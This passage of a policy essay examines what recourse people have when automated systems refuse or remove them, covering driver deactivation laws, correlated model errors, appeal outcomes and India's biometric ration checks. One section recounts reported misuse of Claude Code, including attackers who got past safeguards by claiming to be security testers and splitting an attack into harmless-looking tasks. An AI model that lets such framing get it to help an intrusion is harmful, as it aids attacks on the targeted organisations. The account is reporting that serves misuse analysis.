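New York's courier law, Local Law 34, is due to take effect in January and may allow a closer comparison. It requires a reason for each removal, progressive discipline, an independent appeals process and, according to Lebowitz, 120 days' notice before a permanent removal. Uber, Instacart and Amazon say it undermines their "business judgments about who is allowed access to their applications". Instacart reports removing about 5% of its workers (some 600 people) in the past year, and Amazon about 2.9% (some 2,100).

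The law's supporters answer the "narrow class" objection by arguing that couriers who fear removal ride faster and take more risks, so the law would make streets safer for everyone. Safer streets would be the kind of wider public interest that Woods found missing, and evidence of it would help the city's case.

The speech argument could also do better in New York than it did in Seattle. In August 2026 the Second Circuit struck down a different city law on First Amendment grounds. That law required delivery apps to share customer data with restaurants (Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*). Uber can cite the ruling to argue that it should not have to hand over riders' complaints. However, a driver who has lost an income needs to know what the accusation was more than a restaurant needs a customer list.

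### When the dangerous user has an AI model

AI developers make the safety argument more urgently, because one account can harm many people at once. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report from August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and extort money from them. Anthropic said it banned the accounts "as soon as we discovered this operation".

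That November Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. At its peak, the operation often made several requests a second. Even at one request a second, an account given 14 days' notice of a ban could make about 1.2 million more requests.

The argument about evasion is stronger here too. The spies had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Telling them which request had given them away would have helped them avoid detection next time.

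But real security testers make very similar requests, so a system that catches such attackers will sometimes catch testers too. A developer could suspend a tester at once and still let a reviewer check, within a day or two, who the client was and whether the client had agreed to the test. The reviewer wouldn't have to explain how the system had flagged the tester. Banned users can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware, without the developer having to provide anything. That model may be less capable, which hurts legitimate testers but protects other people when the user is a criminal.

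These arguments don't justify every refusal by a developer. Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf over a rival's plan to buy it, and nobody had accused Windsurf's users of anything dangerous. Google has already accepted some limits on its freedom to refuse by promising to warn people who misuse its AI tools and to block only the tool concerned.

### The drivers' answer

The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, called Woods's ruling "misguided", and its president, Bhairavi Desai, said it showed "extreme pro-corporation bias". The law's sponsors gave more of an argument, saying that drivers need basic due process so that they don't lose their livelihoods "without notice or an opportunity to appeal". Neither side proposed keeping violent drivers on the road, and the law's exceptions for fraud and egregious misconduct gave the companies much of what they wanted.

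Uber should arguably be free to suspend an accused driver while it investigates. New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission suspends the licences of drivers who have been arrested but not convicted, and a federal judge recently threw out a proposed class action over the practice (Law360's *NYC Beats Taxi Drivers' Unfair Suspensions Suit*). It would be odd to make Uber wait longer than the city does when a passenger reports an assault.

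A New York State bill, A. 10101, proposes a compromise on who pays when an accusation turns out to be unfounded. If a company removes a driver for alleged egregious misconduct that it can't substantiate, back pay would start only 15 days after the removal. An innocent driver who normally earns $150 a day would lose $2,250 before then. The company could suspend drivers without hesitation, but it would have a good reason to finish investigating within two weeks.

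Even a short suspension with a proper review would have been much better for Hardin. The company can reinstate drivers it removed by mistake without giving up its standards, and it gains nothing by keeping them off the road.

### Which guarantees are vulnerable

Freedom of contract is the only one of these arguments that counts against every guarantee, because it implies that a company owes people nothing beyond what it agreed to. It is also the easiest to answer. The law already bars companies from refusing people because of their race, and carriers stayed in business for centuries while having to justify refusals.

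The argument about evasion counts mostly against requiring providers to give reasons, although that guarantee demands the least of them. It doesn't count against a minimum service. Calder could give every resident four rides a month, whatever their score, without the dispatcher having to reveal how it calculated the scores.

The cost of taking on bad risks is a serious objection to making a lender finance people who probably won't repay, but not to reviewing its refusals, because a good review brings back customers who would have repaid.

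For safety reasons, users can't have an unconditional right to a particular service, such as a seat in a car with a driver. It is also unreasonable to require a full hearing before removing a user when the accusation is serious and credible. But safety doesn't justify denying the user a hearing afterwards or refusing them a different kind of ride. The dispatcher can refuse to send Colin another driver and still owe him a way to reach the hospital, as long as someone can take him safely.

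## Does an AI refusal leave people with nowhere else to go?

Colin needs a ride to hospital, but he doesn't need it from the dispatcher if one of Calder's taxi firms will take him. Where people can quickly find another provider after a refusal, competition may give them most of what an exit right would, and the case for leaving each provider free to refuse is fairly strong. Correlated rejection undermines both, because the next provider is then likely to refuse too.

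### Ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the lenders decide independently and all applicants have the same chance with each, the probability that all ten refuse a given applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Lenders that share a model count as one lender in this calculation.

| How the lenders decide | Separate decisions | Share of applicants whom all ten refuse |
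|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 10 | 0.00001% |
| Eight share a model, two decide alone | 3 | 0.8% |
| Nine share a model, one decides alone | 2 | 4% |
| All share a model | 1 | 20% |

When lenders all use the same model, the first to switch to an independent one cuts the share of people who can't get a loan from 20% to 4%, while a tenth independent lender helps almost nobody.

But real applicants don't all have the same chance of being refused. Suppose one applicant in ten is such a bad risk that each lender has a 90% chance of refusing them, and each lender refuses about 12% of the rest. The average refusal rate is still 20% and the lenders still share nothing, but about 3.5% of applicants are now refused by all ten, nearly all of them bad risks. So a high rate of applicants being refused by every lender doesn't prove that the lenders share a model, or that they have made a mistake.

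### How providers come to refuse the same people

The simplest reason an AI refusal can leave people with nowhere else to go is that providers share a vendor. Mary Louis could face her SafeRent score with any landlord who bought it, and one of Calder's taxi firms buys its fraud scores from the same company that supplies the dispatcher.

Separate models can also make the same mistake if they use the same data. If a credit bureau records a debt against the wrong person, every lender that reads the file will count it against them. Shared training data can cause the same problem more subtly. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this on credit and census records. It calls the result outcome homogenisation, and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly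 refuse 20% of applicants, and their errors are independent, both will refuse the same 4%. If both actually refuse the same 12%, the measure is 3.

Models trained on the same records generally scored higher on this measure than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although their error rates were nearly equal. A lender that checked only its own model's accuracy would miss the difference. Checking for racial bias might not reveal it either, because the failures were concentrated much more on particular individuals than on racial groups.

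Many AI products also adapt the same base model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company. The 2022 experiments gave mixed results on whether this makes failures more uniform. Image classifiers built on a shared base model failed less uniformly than classifiers trained from scratch on one small dataset, while for text the result depended on the method of adaptation.

Firms that share a blacklist deliberately reject the same people. In 2021 Uber and Lyft set up a programme to share information about American drivers they had removed for the most serious assaults. That is easy to defend, since a violent driver could otherwise switch apps. But if Calder's firms shared a list of everyone suspected of fraud, both taxi firms could turn Farid away without looking at the roadworks.

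### From theory to job applicants

Early research was mostly theoretical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own judgement or a more accurate ranking available to both. They proved that both firms may sensibly choose the shared ranking and yet hire worse people on average than if each had used its own judgement. This can happen because the second firm to hire takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm's choice, instead of making an independent judgement.

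That result concerns the quality of hiring, whereas Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* focuses more on the people turned away. It argues that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself, but becomes troubling when a whole sector repeats it, because that closes off people's opportunities. For example, one landlord's arbitrary rule is tolerable if renters can go to another landlord who doesn't have it.

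*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared rival commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets. On one set of 2,000 speech recordings, three services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improvements over the next few years didn't help these cases much. When one service improved, cases that both rivals got wrong made up only 10% of its gains, although they were 27% of the cases it could have improved on.

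The best evidence from real decisions about people comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games, covering about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. It kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so several employers could assess someone on the same poor results.

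Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. On average, pymetrics turned down 41.8% of applications. If its decisions were independent, roughly 3% of people applying to four positions and 0.02% of those applying to ten would get no recommendation. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the researchers' more careful calculation also found significantly more people with no recommendation than chance would produce.

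Bommasani and colleagues then compared these results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. There, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be a feature of centralised screening. But the earlier researchers deliberately made their fictional applicants about equally attractive to employers, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and as with the ten lenders, those differences alone can produce a group whom everyone rejects. The pymetrics records don't separately measure how good the applicants were, so they can't show how many of the 4% deserved better.

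A simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models gave a more hopeful result, with every applicant recommended by at least 52 of them. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the simulation limited people to positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. A job seeker might manage 25 applications, but a tenant who has to pay a fee for each one might not be able to afford that many.

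### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so providers gain less than one might expect by avoiding a shared vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

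Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were plainly unsuitable, so 20% is not an error rate. In a second simulation, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

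In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) separated shared mistakes from shared good judgement more successfully. They asked ten models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, and tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If the models had chosen at random, the share would have been about 1%.

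Much of the increase probably reflects better judgement, since qualifications explained more of the models' choices after post-training. But qualifications can't explain the gap in rejection rates by age. The researchers gave otherwise identical profiles different names and graduation dates, and at least nine models rejected 20.1% of the older applicants but 14.5% of the younger ones. The models were fairly small, however, and the profiles were much simpler than real CVs.

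Models have also made similar errors in tests of quite different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. This is worrying for borrowers because a loan decision is also a kind of forecast.

A refused person, though, mainly needs one provider to get the decision right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a lending market with the same pattern, someone who needs only one approval could do well if they can find the lender that would give it.

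Comparing providers two at a time is also a risky way to judge a market. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. A standard calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, if lenders' refusals followed a similar pattern, a regulator who measured only how often pairs of lenders agreed could miss about half the people whom every lender refuses.

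None of these tests used real loan or tenancy decisions, and many lenders still use conventional statistical scores, so the tests don't measure how many borrowers or tenants have nowhere else to go. They do show that buying models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent decisions.

### How concentrated are the markets?

Bommasani and colleagues warn in their pymetrics study that market shares are a poor guide to whether different systems will reject the same people. One vendor may build quite different models for its customers, and models from rival vendors may refuse the same people.

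The United States has thousands of lenders but only three nationwide credit bureaus, and FICO, which makes the best-known credit score, says 90% of top American lenders use its scores. Borrowers can therefore apply to many lenders but get far fewer independent assessments of their credit. Tenant screening is similar, because many companies sell reports based on the same court records and credit files.

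Ride-hailing has fewer companies. Uber took about three-quarters of American sales in 2024 and Lyft nearly all the rest, though driverless taxis have since added a rival in some cities. A driver who loses an Uber account may have only one other large app to try. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world market in 2025, but a customer banned by one can go to the other two or to many smaller companies, unless the companies share the information behind the ban.

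### Do varied models shut out fewer people?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the best case against worrying about shared algorithms. Suppose three people apply for two jobs. One will go without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. Using different algorithms can change who misses out, but it doesn't create a third job. The paper extends the argument to lending, since lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

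This is convincing for rented homes. If 100 families want 90 flats, ten will go without whichever tenants the landlords choose, and only more flats will reduce that number. It is less convincing for loans, because a lender that distrusts its applicants can buy government bonds instead. It is barely convincing for rides and online accounts. When Calder's dispatcher removes Gwen on a quiet morning, nobody else gains a ride, and Google's ban on Noah didn't free up an account for another developer. In these markets, providers that make different mistakes can leave fewer people without service.

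*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a model of hiring to conclude that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can be high even when a few people fare terribly, and exit rights exist mainly for those people.

Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that firms sharing an algorithm may never discover its mistakes. If every firm passes over the same person, none of them learns that the person would have done well. In their simulations, groups that learned independently were better at finding the best option than one group with shared information. Gwen has this problem with the dispatcher, because she can't build a record of undisputed fares while nobody will drive her.

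People also make similar mistakes to one another. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Toups and colleagues found that skin specialists' successes and failures were more uniform than those of diagnostic software. A loan officer who reads a mistaken credit file will probably repeat the mistake. But human prejudice can vary a lot between firms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) cites research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so a victim of that bias had a fair chance of better treatment elsewhere.

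New models can also help people rejected under older ones. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from Upstart, an online lender, whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, with average interest rates 16% lower. The figures came from the company, but they fit Hedden and Raghavan's argument that a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals overlook. To do that, it needs information that the usual score leaves out. A landlord who read Louis's references could have found a reliable tenant. Calder's taxi firms have no way to tell Gwen from a rider who won't pay, unless she can show them her ride history.

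### What would settle it for one market

A regulator would need to follow the same people from one provider to the next. Ordinary statistics rarely allow this, because each company reports only its own totals. For lending, the regulator would need to know:

- who applied where, and which lenders refused them
- which scores, files and blacklists each lender used
- how long refused people took to find a loan, and at what interest rate
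- whether they would have repaid

The hardest thing to find out is whether the people refused would have repaid, since someone who never gets a loan can't repay it. Lenders could approve a small random sample of the people they would normally refuse to see how many repay. The regulator could test whether shared scores cause the refusals by looking at what happens when a large lender changes vendor. If the people it used to refuse start getting loans there while other lenders still turn them away, the old score was probably part of the problem. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments of this sort.

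Calder could start with a much cheaper test: take 200 riders whom the dispatcher has removed, have someone review their cases properly, and ask both taxi firms which riders they would accept. Suppose the review clears 150 and at least one firm would take 140 of those. Competition would give most wrongly removed riders somewhere to go, and the city would know which ten still needed a ride. If the firms would take only 20, making it easier to switch apps would do very little for the other 130.

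## Do fallbacks restore access in practice?

The other 130 riders would have to get their old accounts back. A right to a review helps Gwen only if someone restores her account before she misses dialysis. The most useful figures on how often this happens are for ride-hailing drivers, because Chicago keeps a register of driver removals and Washington State has contracted with a union to contest those removals. Comparable figures for riders, borrowers and tenants are hard to find.

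### Chicago's 3.5%

Between January 1, 2019 and July 20, 2026, ride-hailing companies removed more than 30,000 drivers in Chicago. About 3.5% of them, or just over 1,000 people, got back onto the apps, according to data that the news publication Capital & Main obtained from the city.

Both companies say their appeals are fair. Lyft says it phones the driver, sends an email if nobody answers, and accepts documents in reply. Uber says people review every appeal, and its *Fairness in the driver seat* shows the screens on which a driver can upload photos or video. Drivers complain that they have to argue their case through an app, which is especially hard for those who speak English as a second language. Gregory Hardin, who lost his account after buying a new iPhone, wrote Uber a long appeal and then emailed repeatedly, but the company didn't reverse its decision.

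The 3.5% could mean that most removals were correct or that most appeals fail. The city's data can't show which, because they don't separate valid removals from mistaken ones, as Knowles and Green (2026) point out in *Uber deactivation blunder*. The data do show that allegedly fraudulent information or documents account for a growing share of removals, from just under 20% in 2024 to almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026.

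Aiesha Knowles, a single mother, failed to regain her Uber account on appeal after the company rejected her temporary licence as fake. A forged licence is a good reason to remove a driver, but appeals should work well in such cases because someone can check the licence with the office that issued it. Knowles called Uber about eight times and waited up to 72 hours for the result of an electronic appeal, which she lost. She had been off the app for about three months when a television station asked Uber about her. Within days, the company restored her account, apologised and paid her an estimate of her lost earnings.

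More drivers then contacted the station. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes one driver whose new licence left out his middle initial and another whose licence showed her married name. Uber had removed both for fraud. It reinstated them and most of the other drivers whose cases the station passed on to it.

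People with strong evidence are more likely to call a television station, so this success rate can't be generalized to the other 30,000 removals. The cases do show that someone with a genuine document could lose an ordinary appeal. Reinstatement doesn't always mean that the company admits a mistake. Uber said it let one driver back because it had banned him "under previous policies", but it still says his inspection form had altered dates.

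### When a union handles the appeal

Washington State offers the best comparison. Seattle opened a resolution centre for removed drivers in July 2021, run by the Drivers Union, and a statewide scheme took over in 2023. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the union handles a case. A field representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language. The union's lawyers then ask the company for its reasons and try to settle. If that fails, a panel that includes a neutral member can make a binding decision and award back pay.

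*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) covers about 1,400 of the Seattle centre's cases. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back. More than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy sent in place of an original.

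The centre's early results looked much worse. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* counts 479 represented drivers and 140 restored accounts in the first six months, when many cases had only just begun. Results were worse still in a New York survey of appeals made without this kind of help. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* reports that 95% of the removed drivers who had appealed said they were still locked out. Drivers who had regained their accounts had less reason to answer the survey, so 95% is probably too high for appeals in general.

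| Place and period | Drivers counted | Share back on the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2019 to July 2026 | Everyone removed | About 3.5% |
| New York survey | Respondents who had appealed | About 5% |
| Seattle, July to December 2021 | Drivers the union represented | 29%, with many cases recent |
| Seattle, July 2021 to January 2023 | Drivers the union assisted | About 80% |

Chicago's figure covers everyone removed, while Seattle's covers only drivers who got help, so the difference between them doesn't show that a union makes an appeal over twenty times as likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 drivers in one city lose their accounts and 44 of them reach the union. If 80% of those 44 win, 35 drivers return to work. That city would have an 80% success rate among drivers the union helped and a 3.5% return rate among all drivers removed.

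The cases differ too. In the Seattle centre's first six months, background checks and customer complaints each made up 27% of its caseload, while fraud allegations made up less than 1%. The state scheme covers only removals or restrictions lasting at least three days, according to Washington L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, and excludes the most serious allegations. Lyft objected that the Seattle study ignored drivers who had asked the company for a review. If Lyft had already corrected its simplest mistakes, the union's cases were harder than average, which makes the 80% figure more impressive. But if drivers with weak cases didn't contact the union, its cases were easier.

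Still, the union won cases that drivers had lost, or would probably have lost, in a company's own appeal process. Its 2021 report describes a couple from Gambia who bought a new car for $50,000 so that they could drive in shifts. A mechanic wrote 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form, and the company removed them for fraud. They sent a corrected form with an explanation, but the company replied, "Our decision is final."

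The union's success could come from its interviews, its lawyers, or the threat of arbitration and back pay. Most cases end in a settlement, which suggests that the threat matters. A city that copied the interviews but not the binding arbitration panel might get a much lower success rate.

Outside bodies in Europe also overturn many platform decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with an online platform to a certified settlement body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But the platform doesn't have to follow the ruling, so a user can win and still not get the post or account back.

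### A hundred and eleven days

The Seattle drivers who got their accounts back waited a median of 111 days. Gwen would miss about 48 dialysis sessions in that time.

Anwar Abdella, who had driven for Uber for nearly ten years, waited even longer. In September 2022 two drunk passengers attacked him after he pulled over so that one of them could be sick. The police decided he wasn't at fault, but Uber had already removed him. He says Uber ignored him until March, when the resolution centre got an answer, and he regained his account only in August. He kept driving for Lyft, where there was so much less business that he compared it to working part time. The rival app was a partial fallback, but it wasn't enough to support his family.

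Back pay should make up for some of the delay. By the time of the FareShare study, Washington's drivers had recovered about $3.5 million and the union had helped reinstate more than 1,400 of them, which is about $2,500 for each reinstated driver. Under Seattle's original rules, a driver whose company didn't supply earnings records could claim $200 a day, or $22,200 for a wait of 111 days. Many drivers earn less than $200 a day, and some will have regained their accounts without any money, so $2,500 isn't necessarily unfair, but it is much less than a full-time driver would lose over such a wait. Teamsters Local 117's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025) gives a later total of more than $11.5 million and nearly 2,000 drivers reinstated, though the money also covers other breaches of labour standards.

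One cause of delay was collecting earnings records. To claim back pay, a driver has to show what they earned in the 12 weeks before the removal, and those records are in the app. Some drivers couldn't open it because the company had locked them out. For the others, union staff photographed each earnings screen and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Rao and colleagues built a tool that collects the records automatically, and found that it could cut the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. A law requiring companies to send the earnings record with the notice of removal could prevent much of this work.

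Uber's appeals in Chicago were much faster, and Aiesha Knowles got an answer within days. But the answer was wrong, and she fell behind on her car payments because she had to wait another three months for the right one. A deadline for replying to appeals can encourage companies to refuse quickly. To help someone in Gwen's position, the law would need to set a deadline for restoring access, or require the company to keep serving her until it has a proper answer.

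### A fingerprint before the rice

India offers the closest thing to an experiment on a machine that controls access to a necessity. Its public distribution system provides subsidised food to about 800 million people through local dealers. In 2016 and 2017 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a biometric check, usually a fingerprint, before a dealer could give a household its ration. The check used Aadhaar, India's national identity number.

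Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, randomly chose which areas got the check first. Of 132 administrative blocks, with about 15 million beneficiaries in total, 87 introduced it early and the other 45 served as the comparison group. Surveys in early 2017 compared what households in the two groups received.

By itself, the identity check didn't reduce leakage, meaning grain the government supplied but households never got. It made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household. Households that hadn't already registered an identity number received 10% less on average than they otherwise would have. The average would be the same whether each of these households lost a tenth of its rice, which it could probably manage, or one in ten lost all of it, which would be a disaster for those families.

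*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues, explains why the check achieved so little. At most 3% of ration cards were fake, so there were few impostors to catch. Dealers mostly stole by giving people less than their full ration of rice, which a fingerprint scan can't detect.

The worst losses came in July 2017, when the state started using the new digital records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. It subtracted the grain that, according to the records, each dealer should still have had in stock, including grain from earlier months that many dealers no longer had. In the first month, an extra 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries in the 87 blocks, got no food from the programme. The state dropped the policy within four months and brought it back in August 2018.

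The two groups disagree about what this episode shows. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell over the course of the reforms, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze and his co-authors call the fingerprint check "pain without gain" and say that the later fall in leakage was a brief recovery of grain that dealers had taken earlier. They also stress that the July policy was not randomly assigned, so the evidence on it is weaker. The two sides largely agree, however, that many legitimate beneficiaries lost their food because of the reforms.

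The episode also shows how an exemption can stop working while its rules stay the same. Drèze and his co-authors give the example of a widow whose fingerprints are too worn to scan. Before July, a dealer might give her rice anyway, because the government would send him the same amount the next month. Afterwards, the government counted rice he gave out without a scan as still in stock, so helping her reduced his next delivery. The government also exempted some dealers from the new policy when they complained, and Drèze and his co-authors think the damage would otherwise have been worse. The experiment randomised the fingerprint check but not the exemptions, so it can't give a clean estimate of how many households the exemptions protected.

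Calder's dispatcher could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it lets support staff reinstate riders but charges their team's budget whenever a reinstated rider fails to pay. The staff could reinstate Gwen, but they would have a financial reason not to.

Some families in Jharkhand had no chance to ask for an exemption. In 2017 the state cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached. Its own figures for how many range from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Most belonged to real households, and nobody told them or gave a reason. One was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died that September after prolonged hunger. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later reviewed Indian biometric schemes, and the first of their five policy suggestions is to build in safeguards.

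### What human reviewers catch

Uber says that it removes no driver without human review, and that human reviewers made the mistakes in the Chicago television cases. If so, the mistakes happened despite the human review that many laws now require.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He thinks that requiring oversight can even be harmful, because it reassures the public about a flawed algorithm and lets an agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it.

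Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Participants whose aid failed to mention the same events responded correctly to only 59%. The aid had clearly made them less watchful, though the participants were students and their task was very different from judging a licence.

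People don't always defer to machines, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands that found no general tendency to trust an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. A reviewer with that bias might overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

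*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and offers the most useful evidence for designing a review. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI system, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer is therefore most likely to help when they know something that the system doesn't. Calling the licensing office, for example, adds much more than looking again at the same blurred photograph of a licence. In Farid's case, the reviewer needs a map of the roadworks more than training in how the fraud model works.

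American legislators are starting to recognise this difference. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, finds that human-review bills range from vague requirements for "human involvement" to detailed rules. Some of the weaker bills exempt a company from disclosing that it used AI if a person reviews the document, and a quick glance can be enough. A stronger Californian bill, SB 947, would require a reviewer to gather independent evidence before an employer acts on an algorithm's recommendation about a worker. An early draft of another Californian bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that push staff to accept a system's output. A similar rule would suit reviewers who have to clear hundreds of flagged accounts a day.

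### Why a reversal rate proves little

A low reversal rate can occur in both a good system and a terrible one, yet companies and regulators often judge a review process by this rate. Suppose Calder's dispatcher removes 10,000 people and later reinstates 350, or 3.5%, the same rate as in Chicago. For simplicity, assume that all 350 deserved to return.

Readers can't tell from the dispatcher's 350 reversals how many wrongly removed people are still without their accounts. If 4% of the 10,000 removals were wrongful, the dispatcher made 400 mistakes and left 50 uncorrected. If 20% were wrongful, it made 2,000 mistakes and left 1,650 uncorrected.

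A higher reversal rate isn't necessarily better either. The dispatcher could raise it by removing more innocent people and then reinstating them, or by discouraging all but the strongest appeals. An AI developer that published only its bans, appeals and reversals would leave people like Noah with the same uncertainty.

Calder can find out which case it is in by auditing a random sample of removals, including people who never appealed. If 20% of all removals are wrongful, a sample of 400 files will usually give an answer between 16% and 24%. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

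1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.04

or about four percentage points. If the true rate is 4%, the margin is about two points. The audit could therefore easily tell the two cases apart, at the cost of reading 400 files instead of 10,000.

The auditors will make mistakes too, and this matters most when wrongful removals are rare. Suppose they spot 90% of wrongful removals but also object to 5% of the justified ones. If 4% of removals were wrongful, they would report 8.4%, more than double the real figure. If 20% were wrongful, they would report 22%, which is close enough. A second person could check every file the first auditor objects to, which would remove many of the false alarms.

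Files can also mislead auditors in the other direction. Farid's file shows expensive detours but nothing about roadworks, so an auditor who reads only the file will probably side with the dispatcher. The auditors should ask the people in the sample for their side, even though this takes longer and some won't reply.

### What to count

An error rate shows how many people need a fallback. To learn whether the fallback reaches them, a regulator would also have to follow people through each stage:

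- awareness: the share of removed people who know that they can appeal, and how
- use: the share of those people who do appeal
- reversals: the share of appeals that restore access
- time to restoration: how many days pass before the person can use the service again
- audited error: the share of all removals that independent reviewers find wrongful

An appeal process with a high success rate can still leave most people locked out if many never learn about it or use it. Suppose the dispatcher wrongly removes 1,000 drivers. If 60% know about the appeal, half of those use it, and 80% of those win, then 240 drivers get back to work. An advertised 80% success rate would be accurate, even though 760 innocent drivers would remain locked out. If reviewers never rejected an innocent driver, only 60 more would get back to work. Telling every removed driver about the appeal would restore access for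 160 more, if the newly informed drivers appealed and won at the same rates.

Notice is also relatively easy to provide. Washington requires companies to give removed drivers the union's contact details, and the union accepts cases by phone, web form, email or in person at its office. In 2021 its staff could speak with drivers in more than a dozen languages.

The median time to restore access can hide both quick corrections and year-long waits, so the dispatcher should also report the share of wrongly removed riders it restores within three days. After that, Gwen may no longer be well enough to use the account.

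## How unconditional can a guarantee be, and who pays for it?

Gwen could wait out a slow appeal if somebody else had to drive her in the meantime. Some schemes already guarantee a basic service to people whom ordinary companies turn away. The EU has one for bank accounts, American states have them for car insurance, and several countries have them for electricity. Lawmakers designed these schemes before AI intermediaries were common, but had to answer the same questions about whom to cover and who should pay.

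### A bank account for almost anyone

*Directive 2014/92/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2014) lets anyone legally resident in the EU open a basic payment account, including asylum seekers, people with no fixed address, and people who were refused a residence permit but can't be expelled. The bank must decide within ten business days of receiving a complete application. The account must be free or reasonably priced and include whichever of these services the bank offers its other customers: deposits, cash withdrawals, direct debits, transfers and card payments.

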